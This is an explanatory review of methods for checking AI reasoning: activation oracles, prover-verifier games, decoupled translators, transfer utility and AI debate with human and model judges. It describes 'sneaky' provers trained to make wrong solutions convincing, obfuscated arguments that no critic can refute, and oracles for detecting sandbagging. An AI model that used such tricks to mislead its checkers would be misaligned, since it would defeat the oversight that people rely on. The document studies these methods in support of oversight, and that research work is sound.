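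Researchers can test these graphs by experiment. When the model named the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph showed a feature for Texas leading to the answer, Austin. The researchers replaced the activity for Texas with that for California, and the model answered Sacramento, as expected if the graph was right. That prediction could easily have failed, so its success is good evidence that the graph captured something real about how the model reached its answer.

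But the method gave the researchers satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Interpreting a graph can take hours even for a short prompt, and an agent may write millions of tokens. The Dallas test was also easy to judge because people already know the capitals of American states. If a model reasons with concepts that no person has, researchers can still switch a feature off and watch the output change, but they may be unable to name the feature or tell whether the model was right to use it.

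A third approach trains another model to describe activations in words. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) call such models activation oracles. An oracle receives activations from the model under study and a question, such as what secret the model is keeping, and answers in ordinary language. *Activation Oracles* compares their best oracles with earlier methods on four tasks and reports that the oracles did best overall on three. One of the four tasks was to recover a secret word that a model had learned to hint at without saying.

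An oracle's answer is the easiest of these displays to read and possibly the hardest to check. The researchers could mark each answer right or wrong because they had chosen the secret word. An overseer who asks why Astra chose a particular design has no known answer to compare against. An oracle that misreads the activations will usually produce a sentence as fluent as one that reads them correctly, and it may guess from the topic without extracting the reasoning at all.

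An overseer can get some protection by testing what an oracle's description predicts. If the oracle reports that a model is sandbagging to avoid a delayed release, researchers can change what the model believes a high score will lead to and see whether its performance improves. Apollo and OpenAI resolved ambiguous chains of thought in a similar way. This works for motives because people can describe them and manipulate them in a test. If the oracle instead explains why a new encryption method is secure, the overseer still needs a way to check whether the explanation is true.

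## Training models to write solutions that a weaker checker can verify

Developers can train a model to write checkable solutions by rewarding it when a less capable checker can verify them.

Rewarding a model only for correct final answers can make its solutions harder to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family this way on grade-school mathematics. The model solved more problems, but its solutions grew longer because it worked through each problem in several ways, and they eventually became largely unintelligible. According to OpenAI's summary of the work, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people with limited time made nearly twice as many errors judging these solutions as judging less optimised ones.

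### How the game works

Kirchner and colleagues tried to prevent this with a game between two models. A large model, the prover, writes solutions, and a much smaller one, the verifier, scores them. Anil and colleagues had proposed such games in 2021 and tried them on toy problems. Training proceeds in rounds:

1. The prover writes many solutions to problems whose answers the researchers know. The researchers train the verifier to score correct solutions above incorrect ones.
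2. They train the prover by reinforcement learning in two roles, and an instruction in the prompt tells it which role to play. The "helpful" prover earns rewards for correct solutions that the verifier scores highly, and the "sneaky" prover for incorrect solutions that the verifier scores highly.
3. They add the new solutions to the verifier's training data and begin another round. Both models start again from their original state, so only the verifier's data changes.

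A trick that fools the verifier in one round is therefore less likely to work in the next. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, which makes him 45. In the first round, the sneaky prover correctly calculated Shawna's age as 9 but then wrote that 5 × 9 is 36. In the third round, it wrote that Shawna is 3 × 5 = 15 and her father is 5 × 15 = 75. Both multiplications are right, so a reader has to go back to the problem to find the mistake.

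The most successful version of the reward takes several solutions to the same problem and subtracts their average score from each one's score. This table shows how it would treat four hypothetical solutions.

| Solution | Verifier's score, relative to average | Reward if helpful | Reward if sneaky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and convincing | +4 | +4 | −4 |
| Wrong but fairly convincing | +2 | −2 | +2 |
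| Correct but unconvincing | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Wrong and very unconvincing | −5 | −1 | −1 |

The reward in the table penalises the helpful prover equally for correct and wrong solutions that fail to convince the verifier. This probably makes training for correctness less efficient, but a reward that put correctness first worked worse. Under that reward, the two provers developed distinct styles, and Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the verifier learned to recognise these styles instead of judging the mathematics. With the reward in the table, a tiny model could tell the two provers apart almost perfectly at the end of the first round but hardly better than chance in the last.

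### Completeness and soundness

The game is meant to make solutions checkable, which Kirchner and colleagues define by two properties. Let π(x) be the prover's solution to problem x. Let c(x, z) be 1 if solution z is correct and 0 otherwise, and let v(x, z) be 1 if the verifier accepts z and 0 otherwise.

Completeness: for every problem x, c(x, π(x)) = v(x, π(x)) = 1.

Soundness: for every problem x and every prover π′ of the same kind, if c(x, π′(x)) = 0, then v(x, π′(x)) = 0.

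Completeness means that the helpful prover always solves the problem and the verifier always accepts its solution. Soundness means that no prover of the same kind, however deceptive, can get the verifier to accept a wrong solution. A verifier that rejects everything is sound but useless. Soundness is much stricter than a low false-acceptance rate on a sample of ordinary mistakes, because accepting even one wrong solution violates it.

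Kirchner and colleagues prove that, in an idealised game, the best outcome for a verifier that moves first has both properties. If the verifier accepted even one wrong solution, the sneaky prover would find and use it, so the verifier does best by accepting none. The proof assumes that provers can produce any solution and that both sides play perfectly, neither of which is true of neural networks.

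The researchers measured soundness by training new sneaky provers to attack each verifier. These attackers generally needed more training to succeed against verifiers from later rounds. After the first round, no attack succeeded within 8,000 training steps against a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's computing power. A verifier with a thousandth remained vulnerable until the fifth round. These results cover only the attacks the researchers tried.

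The gap in ability also has to be the right size. A verifier with a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power was apparently too weak to check anything, and the prover produced repetitive nonsense. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust from round to round. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a sneaky prover can more easily anticipate the mistakes of a verifier that resembles it, though poor training settings may also explain the result. If resemblance does help the prover, a company that checks its best model with another copy of that model may be giving up some protection.

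### How well people could check the solutions

In the main human study, 75 people judged solutions from different stages of training, with 45 seconds for each. The researchers excluded four people who did no better than chance and collected 15,983 judgements. Each person saw a balance of correct and incorrect solutions, so accepting more solutions regardless of correctness would not have raised their accuracy.

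People judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and more quickly as the rounds went on. By the end, they judged its solutions about as well as they had judged the untrained prover's, although the trained prover solved substantially more problems. The game used no human judgements in training, so making solutions easier for a small model to check also made them easier for people to check.

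But the helpful prover gained only about half as much accuracy as a model trained for correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss the legibility tax. On their grade-school problems, the helpful prover reached roughly 60 per cent accuracy and the model trained for correctness alone reached roughly 80 per cent.

People became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions over the rounds, which suggests that its errors became harder for both people and the verifier to find. But this was a pilot with ten people who saw the rounds in order over a month, so they may simply have grown tired. If the effect is real, a simple explanation is that the people, unlike the verifier, had not been trained on thousands of deceptive solutions.

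The helpful and sneaky provers are also the same model with different instructions, so the model that writes clear, correct solutions has also been trained to write convincing wrong ones. The trained verifier offers readers some protection, but relying on it means trusting another model's judgement.

The training also requires problems with known answers. Kirchner and colleagues hope that a model trained on many such problems would still write checkable solutions to problems whose answers nobody knows, but they trained on only one kind of problem and did not test this.

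### Checks that allow for human error

Another way to limit deception is to choose a test that a wrong answer will probably fail, however cleverly the model presents it. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, analyse how well a person who sometimes makes mistakes can check a claim this way.

Suppose a model gives C as the product of two 10-by-10 matrices (tables of numbers), A and B. Multiplying them directly takes 1,000 multiplications. Instead, the checker can pick a random list r of ten zeros and ones and compare A(Br) with Cr, which takes only 100 multiplications and some addition. If C is wrong, the two results differ at least half the time, as long as the model gives C before the checker picks r. A wrong C has at most a 1 in 32 chance (about 3 per cent) of passing five such tests.

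Suppose the checker makes a mistake in 2 per cent of the tests, and that any mistake makes a correct product appear to fail. A correct product then passes all five tests with probability 0.98⁵, or about 90 per cent. With 20 tests, a wrong product has less than one chance in a million of passing, ignoring mistakes that hide an error, but a correct product passes only 67 per cent of the time. The checker has to choose a number of tests that keeps the chances of accepting a wrong product and rejecting a correct one acceptably low. Zhang and colleagues also model how this choice depends on the checker's expertise, effort and fatigue.

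This method doesn't require insight into the model, but someone must know how likely each test is to expose a wrong answer. Such tests exist for mathematics and timetables, but not for most questions about policy or medicine. The researchers also had pairs of AI models question each other about difficult exam problems, where the likelihood of exposing a wrong answer was unknown. For some pairs but not others, the answers left unrevised after questioning were more accurate than the rest.

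### Separating solving from explaining

A model that must find an answer and present it convincingly in the same text may do worse at both, so Kirchner and colleagues suggested letting one model solve the problem however it likes and training a second to rewrite the solution for the checker. This could also avoid the risk that a model trained to write acceptable reasoning learns to hide its intentions.

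Kim and Lee (2026) tested this arrangement on grade-school mathematics in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. They first trained a solver for correctness alone. They then trained a translator to turn the solver's work into a solution that convinces a small verifier, alongside a sneaky translator trained to make wrong answers convincing.

The solver answered 57.0 per cent of 1,024 test problems correctly, and its translated solutions were correct for 56.9 per cent. Kim and Lee's version of the original game, in which a single model both solved and explained the problems, scored only 22.3 per cent.

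The small loss in translation is not surprising, because the translator saw the solver's answer and was told to end with it, which it did 99.8 per cent of the time. The original game's low score may also make the legibility tax look larger than it is. Kim and Lee used a different training algorithm from Kirchner and colleagues, told the sneaky prover the right answers, and stopped after four rounds. They acknowledge that their prover might have done better if it could have reasoned before writing its solution.

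Their models were also small and old. The solver and translator came from Llama 2, released by Meta in 2023, and the verifier from a 1.5-billion-parameter model released in 2024. More importantly, Kim and Lee did not test human checkers, so nobody knows whether people could have identified the roughly 43 per cent of translated answers that were wrong.

The translator also has some incentive to make wrong answers convincing. In the formal version of the game, it has to argue for the solver's answer whether or not that answer is right. The reward used in training penalises convincing translations of wrong answers by at most about 1.7 points, but it deducts 2 points for a translation that scores below average.

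### Whether a translation keeps the reasons

Kim and Lee call a translator "faithful" when its final answer matches the solver's. This is a much weaker condition than faithfulness to the process that produced the answer, and one of their own examples shows how much it can miss. In that example, a library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, so the correct total is 42 + 126 = 168.

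Before training, the translator included this addition. After eight rounds, it gave yesterday's number as 42 books, calculated today's as 3 × 42 = 126, and then wrote "Answer: 168" without explaining where 168 came from. The sneaky translator showed the same two steps and answered 126.

Kim and Lee present the shorter translation as an improvement, but it omits the only step that distinguishes the right answer from the wrong one. A hurried reader might prefer the sneaky version, because its answer matches its last calculation. Any careful reader could supply the missing addition here, but on a harder problem the checker might not know what was missing. One example can't show how often such omissions happen, but it does show that the reward allows them, because the reward depends on the final answer and the verifier's score, not directly on whether the steps lead to the answer.

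A complete translation can also misrepresent how the solver reached its answer, for example by deriving an answer that the solver had only guessed. A checker can still use the translation to verify the answer, but monitors looking for cheating need the solver's original reasoning, so a developer would have to keep it and show it to them.

Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution*, instead trained the reasoning itself. They cut a model's chain of thought off partway and had three other models continue it. They rewarded the first model whenever another model reached the same answer, right or wrong. The idea is that if other models can follow the reasoning to the same answer, that reasoning is more likely to be what produced the answer.

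This reward alone reduced the average accuracy of two 14-billion-parameter models by 3.2 and 2.2 percentage points. Adding separate training on correct answers raised accuracy above its original level, but both models still scored one to two points below versions trained only for correctness. The legibility tax was much smaller in this experiment than in the prover-verifier games, but the other models were about as capable as the one they were following. A weaker checker might need more explanation, which could reduce accuracy further.

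The improvement in faithfulness was modest. In one test, the researchers added a hint to each question and examined the cases where the hint changed the model's answer. One model mentioned the hint in about 66 per cent of these cases before it was trained to make its reasoning easy to follow, and in about 68 per cent afterwards.

### Measuring how much a weaker model can use

Roytburg and colleagues measured how useful existing models' reasoning is to weaker models. They collected 84,396 reasoning traces from 12 open models working on competition mathematics, law-school logic puzzles and graduate-level science questions. They showed two small models the beginning of each trace and recorded whether the small models could finish the problem correctly.

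Their main measure, transfer utility, is the average success rate over all the points at which they cut the traces:

transfer utility = (1/|X|) × Σ μ(x), summed over every x in X

Here X is the set of cut points, |X| is their number, and μ(x) is the share of problems that the small models solve after seeing the first x per cent of the trace. This hypothetical example uses five cut points, while the researchers used up to 50.

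| Share of trace shown | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% | Transfer utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 3.0 ÷ 5 = 0.60 |
| Model B | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.7 ÷ 5 = 0.34 |

The small models can finish every problem once they have seen the full trace from either model. Model A's steps help them throughout, but Model B's help little until the answer appears at the end.

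A model could get a high score by stating the answer in its first sentence and explaining nothing. Roytburg and colleagues therefore recalculated the scores using only the part of each trace before the correct answer first appeared, and the ranking of the models stayed similar. *Reasoning that Travels* (2026) finds that the value of a partial trace also depends on how competent the receiving model is and whether it may continue reasoning or must answer at once. In Roytburg and colleagues' tests, however, different small receiving models produced much the same ranking.

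In a study of 12 models, accuracy and transfer utility had a correlation of −0.39, so more accurate models tended to write reasoning that was less useful to weaker ones. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate, at 81 per cent, but came eleventh in transfer utility.

The evidence for a general trade-off is weak. Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek R1 shared third place in accuracy, at 70 per cent, and came first and third in transfer utility. The reported correlation apparently counts each model separately on each set of questions. The correlation between the overall rankings of the 12 models is only about −0.17, and it rises to about 0.27 without OpenAI's two models. Kimi and R1 wrote much longer traces than most of the others, so accurate models, given enough space, seem able to write reasoning that weaker models can use.

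Developers could also train for this directly. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) rewards a model when a second model reaches the right answer from part of its reasoning, cut off at a random point 30 to 90 per cent of the way through. Existing training may do little to encourage such reasoning. Roytburg and colleagues tested three reward models, which score text for use in training, and found almost no relationship between the models' scores and transfer utility among correct answers.

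### When the checker lacks the facts

Continuing a correct trace and recognising an incorrect one are different abilities. Roytburg and colleagues tested the second by asking small models whether a whole trace was correct. Some of the incorrect traces contained the reasoning models' own errors, and others contained errors that a larger model had planted.

The table shows the results for Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model. Its score for judging traces is the average of the share of wrong traces it rejected and the share of right ones it accepted, so guessing would give 50 per cent.

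| | Mathematics | Logic puzzles | Graduate science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved alone | 21.4% | 20.3% | 27.0% |
| Judging traces with planted errors | 86.5% | 64.6% | 56.9% |
| Judging traces with natural errors | 79.3% | 83.0% | 54.2% |

In mathematics, Phi-3-Mini could solve only a fifth of the problems but judged most of the traces correctly. Scalable oversight depends on checkers being able to judge solutions they could not produce themselves. In graduate science, Phi-3-Mini judged traces little better than chance, even though it solved a slightly larger share of those questions by itself.

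Transfer utility predicted how well Phi-3-Mini judged a model's mathematics, with correlations above 0.8 for both kinds of error. The relationship was weaker in logic. When the errors were planted, higher transfer utility was associated with fewer false alarms but not with more errors caught. In science, the relationship disappeared after the researchers controlled for trace length.

The results for individual models show how large the difference between subjects was:

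| Reasoning model | Rank in transfer utility | Natural errors caught in mathematics | Natural errors caught in science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 1 | 73.0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 | 81.0% | 2.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 9 | 52.0% | 34.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 11 | 34.9% | 25.4% |

In mathematics, Phi-3-Mini caught only about a third of GPT-OSS-120B's errors but four-fifths of R1's. In science, it caught almost none of the errors made by Kimi and R1, the models whose reasoning was most useful to weaker models. It caught more of the errors in the GPT-OSS models' science traces, but only about half of the traces it flagged were wrong, so it was probably flagging them almost at random.

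Roytburg and colleagues attribute the failure in science to what they call a "domain competence barrier". Their instructions for planting errors include an example. A question asks for the kinetic energy of an electron moving at half the speed of light, which depends on a quantity called γ. The correct solution calculates

γ = 1/√(1 − 0.25) = 1.155,

and the altered one calculates

γ = 1/√(1 − 0.5) = 1.414.

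The arithmetic is right in both solutions. To reject the second, the checker has to know that the formula squares the speed, expressed as a fraction of the speed of light, which gives 0.5² = 0.25. Writing out the formula would let the checker confirm that the numbers matched it, but not that the formula itself was right. More detailed steps help a checker find errors in the steps, but this error is in a fact they assume.

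These results come from small models and don't show that raising a model's transfer utility would make its errors easier to catch. Some ability is necessary even in mathematics, where a one-billion-parameter Llama model did no better than chance. Roytburg and colleagues did not test human readers, who might know more science or be better at noticing when they don't know enough.

Their small models had only the question and the trace. A checker with a physics textbook could have looked up the formula for γ, and a developer could require models to cite a source for every fact of this kind. This would help with established science, but if an argument depends on something the model itself discovered, there is no source to cite and somebody has to test the claim.

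## Debates between AI models before human judges

A checker who doesn't know the right formula for γ could get help from another model that knows it and is rewarded for exposing the error. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI models this way. Two models take turns making short statements about a question, and a human judge decides which gave the more true and useful information. The game is zero-sum. The proposal depends on the claim that in such a game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie."

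The example of the steel rod that buckles shows why debate might help. Readers rarely notice a missing step, but an opposing model that knew some engineering could win by mentioning buckling. The judge would then only have to decide whether a long, thin rod bends before it is crushed, and could look that up in any engineering textbook.

Debate is mainly a way to train a model by rewarding answers that survive criticism. After training, the model can answer questions without an opponent. People could also use a debate to decide whether to accept a particular answer, and most experiments with human judges test this use.

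### Narrowing a dispute to one number

Irving and colleagues use the counting of prime numbers to show how a debate can settle a question the judge could never work through. Suppose one model, the proposer, claims there are 173 primes below 1,024, when there are actually 172. The proposer must split the range in half and give a count for each half. The two counts must add up to 173, so at least one of them is wrong. The other model, the critic, picks a half that it disputes, and the proposer must split that half in the same way.

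| Disputed range | Proposer's count | True count |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,023 | 173 | 172 |
| 512 to 1,023 | 76 | 75 |
| 768 to 1,023 | 38 | 37 |
| 896 to 1,023 | 19 | 18 |
| 896 to 959 | 9 | 8 |
| 896 to 927 | 4 | 3 |
| 912 to 927 | 2 | 1 |
| 920 to 927 | 1 | 0 |
| 924 to 927 | 1 | 0 |
| 926 to 927 | 1 | 0 |
| 927 | 1 | 0 |

After ten splits, the proposer is committed to the claim that 927 is prime. The judge sees that 927 is 9 × 103 and declares the critic the winner. The judge has checked ten additions and one multiplication without counting any primes. Each extra split doubles the range a debate can cover, so 100 splits would cover 2¹⁰⁰ numbers. If the proposer had given the right count each time, the critic could have disputed either half at every split and would still have ended at a true statement.

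The same approach could work for arguments in words. Irving and colleagues imagine a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics the judge has never studied. The critic names the first line it considers wrong, and the debate continues until the models disagree about a single inference. The judge may not know what the terms mean but can perhaps still see whether the conclusion follows. Irving and colleagues expect this example to make readers uneasy, and ask whether people are good at checking statements that contain words they do not understand.

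### What the complexity result says

Irving and colleagues also prove a theorem about how much a judge could learn from debate. The theorem models the judge as a polynomial-time procedure, one whose number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Computer scientists use polynomial time as a rough definition of a practical calculation.

Without help, such a judge can answer only questions that it can work out for itself. If a model supplies a solution, the judge can also confirm answers that are hard to find but easy to check, such as the factors of 8,051. A debate goes further because the critic can respond to the solution, the proposer can respond to the critic, and so on. The proposer has a winning strategy if

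∃x₁ ∀x₂ ∃x₃ … H(q, x₁, x₂, x₃, …) = 1.

Here q is the question, the x's are the models' statements in order, and H is the judge's verdict, which is 1 if the judge sides with the proposer. The formula means that the proposer has an opening statement x₁ such that, whatever the critic replies (x₂), the proposer has an answer (x₃), and so on until the judge accepts.

By the theorem, for any problem in the class PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play in a polynomial-length debate leads to the right answer. PSPACE contains every yes-or-no question that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is whether the first player can force a win in a board game with a limit on the number of moves. Working this out directly may require checking a huge number of games, but if two perfect players play one game, a judge who knows only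 the rules can see who wins.

The result relies on several assumptions:

- Both models play optimally, even if that requires an impossible amount of computation.
- The judge follows its procedure exactly, without bias, fatigue or mistakes.
- The judge can verify whatever the final step depends on. Two models cannot usefully debate how a coin landed if nobody ever shows the coin to the judge.
- The question has a definite answer that the judge's procedure can express.

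To use the result in practice, developers would also need a training method that finds near-optimal play. Irving and colleagues call the theorem an analogy and say that only experiments can show whether debate works with people. They worry that judges may stick with what they already believed, and that sophisticated arguments may depend on concepts the judges don't have.

They also point out that a debate can check a long simulation by narrowing the dispute to a single step, but only if chance plays no part. A proposer could forecast that a coin will land heads 100 times in a row, and the critic could not object to any single toss.

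"AI safety via debate" reports an experiment in which the judge was a small image classifier rather than a human. The classifier saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. When the pixels were chosen at random, it identified 59.4 per cent of digits correctly. When an honest and a dishonest player took turns choosing which pixels to reveal, the honest player won 88.9 per cent of the time. But neither player could lie about a pixel, whereas a model debating in words can invent evidence.

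### When neither model can find the flaw

The critic in the prime-counting debate has to know the true count for every range. A real model has limited computing power, which a dishonest proposer can exploit. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) uses factoring to illustrate the problem.

Suppose the proposer claims that a number N, hundreds of digits long, is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. The critic can quickly establish that N is not prime with a standard test that doesn't reveal the factors. The proposer divides the numbers between 1 and N into ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor of N. At least one of these claims is false, but to know which one to dispute, the critic would have to find a factor, and no publicly known method can do that in a reasonable time. If the critic guesses, the debate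 will almost certainly end at a number that does not divide N, and the proposer will win.

In the obfuscated-arguments problem, both models know that an argument contains an error, but neither can find it. The judge cannot rely on the critic's suspicion, because a dishonest critic could make the same claim about a long argument that is entirely correct. In both cases, nearly every step the judge checks will be right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that such arguments arose naturally in earlier experiments, so the problem is not confined to cryptography.

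One solution is for the proposer to write out the whole argument in a form that people can judge. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), an honest model can win such a debate with limited computation. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the human-readable version of a calculation can be far too long to produce, even when the model's own version is short. For example, a model that writes software would have to document how and why every piece of its code works.

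### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a protocol in which the second model no longer has to find the error. The first model, the prover, breaks its claim into subclaims. The second, the estimator, estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true. The prover then picks a subclaim and labels the estimator's probability too high or too low, and the debate moves on to that subclaim. In the last round, a human judges the subclaim. The prover's reward increases with the size of the estimator's error, but only if the prover correctly predicted the direction of the error.

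Suppose a false claim has ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither model can tell which. The estimator can say that each is equally likely to be the false one, which gives every subclaim a 90 per cent chance of being true, and still reject the claim as a whole. Whichever subclaim the prover disputes is probably true, so the estimator is only 10 percentage points off. If the prover hides a flaw in that subclaim the same way, the next error is at most about 1 point, so the prover gains very little by hiding the flaw.

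A dishonest estimator could give the same answer when all ten subclaims are true. Each probability would again be only 10 points off, but the estimator would be completely wrong about the conclusion. The protocol can't distinguish these two cases, so it guarantees an honest prover a win only if the argument is stable.

Suppose the answer to each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion then has a probability of at most ρ × ε of being wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies find effective. If 40 of 60 studies support the drug, critical flaws in 10 of those 40 would leave the evidence evenly split. If the 10 are chosen at random, each supporting study has a 1 in 4 chance of being among them, so ρ is 4. By contrast, a chain of 100 steps that all have to be right has a ρ of 100, because a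 1 per cent chance of error in each step could add up to certain failure.

The protocol therefore works better for conclusions based on many independent pieces of evidence than for those based on long chains of deduction. The prover must also be able to answer every subclaim correctly. A model that has learned to recognise a disease from millions of scans may be right without being able to break its judgement down into such subclaims.

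The protocol tends to reject arguments that do not meet these conditions, even when they are correct. This is a sensible way to fail, but an overseer would lose many good answers. The estimator's computing needs also grow by a factor of 2³ for each subclaim in a round, so ten subclaims increase them by a factor of 2³⁰, or about a billion.

The first version of the main theorem contained an error in the definition of stability, which three of the authors found and corrected. The corrected theorem describes what the best strategies would achieve, but training may not find them. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) found that agents in prover-estimator games instead settled on strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed no information.

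### What human judges gained

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) collected 507 human judgements in five experiments. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters. The questions concerned ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as exascale computing and mirror-image molecules.

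In a debate about supersonic aircraft, for instance, one debater argued that the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, constraining an existing market. The other argued that the government had only funded exploratory research, then lost interest. The first statement is correct. Each participant chose between the two statements, read a debate with three short turns per side, and chose again. Another group instead questioned a single AI adviser that argued for one of the statements.

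The table shows the share of participants who were right before and after. The last two columns give the number who changed their minds in each direction, calculated from the published percentages.

| What participants saw | Participants | Right before | Right after | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 | 4 |
| Debate, before a discussion among people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | 21 | 7 |
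| Debate, before a discussion with two AI models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% | 18 | 14 |
| Single adviser | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 16 | 18 |

Carro and colleagues emphasise the first row, where accuracy rose by 16 percentage points (p = 0.028 after correction for multiple tests). This rise probably exaggerates the benefit, because the group started unusually low and people who are partly guessing tend to score closer to average the second time. The group's final score, 53 right out of 92, is also consistent with random guessing, since the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 47 to 68 per cent.

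The next two groups also read a debate and answered again before any discussion began, so their answers can be combined with the first group's. Across all three groups, accuracy rose from 48.5 to 58.6 per cent. After reading a debate, 58 people switched from a wrong answer to the right one, and 25 did the reverse. If the judgements are independent, the gain of 10 points has a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 5 to 16. Reading a debate therefore seems to have helped, though by less than the headline result suggests.

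The size of the gain also depends on how many people begin with a mistaken view. Carro and colleagues first asked about each topic in general, such as whether anyone had ever developed supersonic aircraft. They kept the numbers of right and wrong general beliefs roughly equal, randomly removing some responses where necessary. In the group of 92, accuracy rose from 20.0 to 44.4 per cent, still below half, among people with the wrong general belief, and from 61.7 to 70.2 per cent among the others. If four-fifths of the group had begun with the right belief, the same changes would have raised overall accuracy by about 12 points instead of 16.

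The comparison with the single adviser is less informative than it looks because the researchers had the adviser argue for each statement in separate runs, so it defended the wrong one about half the time. Anyone who always believed it would have been right about 50 per cent of the time, close to the 48.8 per cent that participants scored. The experiment shows that people could not tell when this adviser was misleading them, even though their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

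But most AI advisers try to give the right answer. Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, chose the right statement about 85 per cent of the time without help. People who trusted an adviser that accurate would have outscored those who read a debate, although they would have had no protection when it was wrong.

The two groups also began about 10 points apart. Their final scores, 57.6 and 48.8 per cent, differ by 9 points with a margin of error of about 15, so the final scores alone do not show that debate was better.

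Another 89 people read a debate and then answered a question about a different aspect of the same topic. Of these, 58.4 per cent answered correctly, compared with 50.6 per cent on the question they answered beforehand. Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit of debate carries over to related questions, because a similar share, 57.6 per cent, answered correctly when asked about the subject of the debate itself. But the experiment was too small to show whether it does. The 58.4 per cent result was not significantly better than chance, and the difference between the two groups could plausibly be as large as 13 to 15 points in either direction.

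### Groups of judges

The best human result came from weighted voting, in which the votes of more confident judges count for more. After the experiments, Carro and colleagues sorted 216 of the judges into 72 groups of three who had seen the same debate, then calculated how each group would have voted. The groups' accuracy under weighted voting rose from 45.8 per cent before the debate to 65.3 per cent afterwards, compared with 62.5 per cent afterwards under an ordinary majority vote.

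Weighting therefore changed the result by two groups out of 72, too few to show that it is better. The benefit of voting itself is unsurprising. If three judges are each right 58.6 per cent of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority will be right about 63 per cent of the time. Larger groups would do better still, but only if the judges' mistakes remained independent. If a debater finds an argument that fools most people, adding judges will make the majority more likely to choose the wrong answer.

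People who talked for a few minutes after the debate became more confident but no more accurate, going from 63.0 to 62.2 per cent correct.

### What the questions could test

None of these questions was beyond human understanding. Participants could have answered many of them with a quick internet search, which the researchers told them not to do. In one debate, the model defending the true statement pointed out that Concorde had entered commercial service in 1976. That fact helps someone who has never heard of Concorde, but it requires no difficult reasoning. The debates mostly supplied facts, and judges who could not look them up had to decide which debater sounded more believable.

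The score is still similar to the roughly 60 per cent that high-school graduates achieved on exam problems when given arguments for and against an answer. Those problems required difficult reasoning, but neither experiment let the two sides narrow their disagreement to a point the judge could check. The debates in Carro and colleagues' study ended after three turns, whether or not the two sides had settled anything. The strongest theoretical argument for debate therefore remains largely untested with human judges.

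The debaters were also ordinary models that had been instructed to debate but not trained to win. A model trained to persuade human judges might become better at explaining the truth, at hiding it, or both.

### AI models as judges

People are too slow and expensive to judge the millions of debates that training might require, so developers would probably use AI judges for most of them. Carro and colleagues also tested models as judges.

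| Judge | Right before debate | Right after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma were statistically significant. The larger models could already answer most of the questions correctly, so debates could add little. The greater danger is that debates can mislead a model, as happened with Gemma, a small open model. It could answer many of the questions correctly on its own, but it abandoned so many correct answers after the debates that its accuracy was no better than chance.

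To imitate people with mistaken beliefs, the researchers also instructed models to hold a false view of the topic. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13 to 8 per cent after a debate, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 4 to 20 per cent. These figures may partly measure how strictly each model follows instructions, because the researchers told the models to answer from the false view but also to change their minds if the debate gave strong enough reasons.

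Adding more copies of the same judge did not help, and requiring three copies to agree reduced accuracy. Panels of seven judges drawn from five different models improved from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent after discussion. But those judges also had different personas, so it is unclear which kind of variety helped.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studied a task closer to training, in which a weaker model labels a stronger model's answer as right or wrong. The study used programming problems and logic puzzles with known answers. Unlike Carro and colleagues' debaters, the critic could agree with the answer. In the comparison condition, the proposer defended its own answer without a critic, which is a fairer baseline than an adviser assigned to the wrong side.

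The last column of the table shows how much debate improved the judge's labels over that baseline. The score, macro-F1, gives equal weight to how well the judge identifies right and wrong answers.

| Debater | Judge | Task | Problems the judge solves alone | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 28.8% | +15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 12.5% | +14.0 points |
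| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 65.2% | +14.0 points |
| GPT-OSS-120B | GPT-OSS-20B | Code | 59.0% | +1.4 points |
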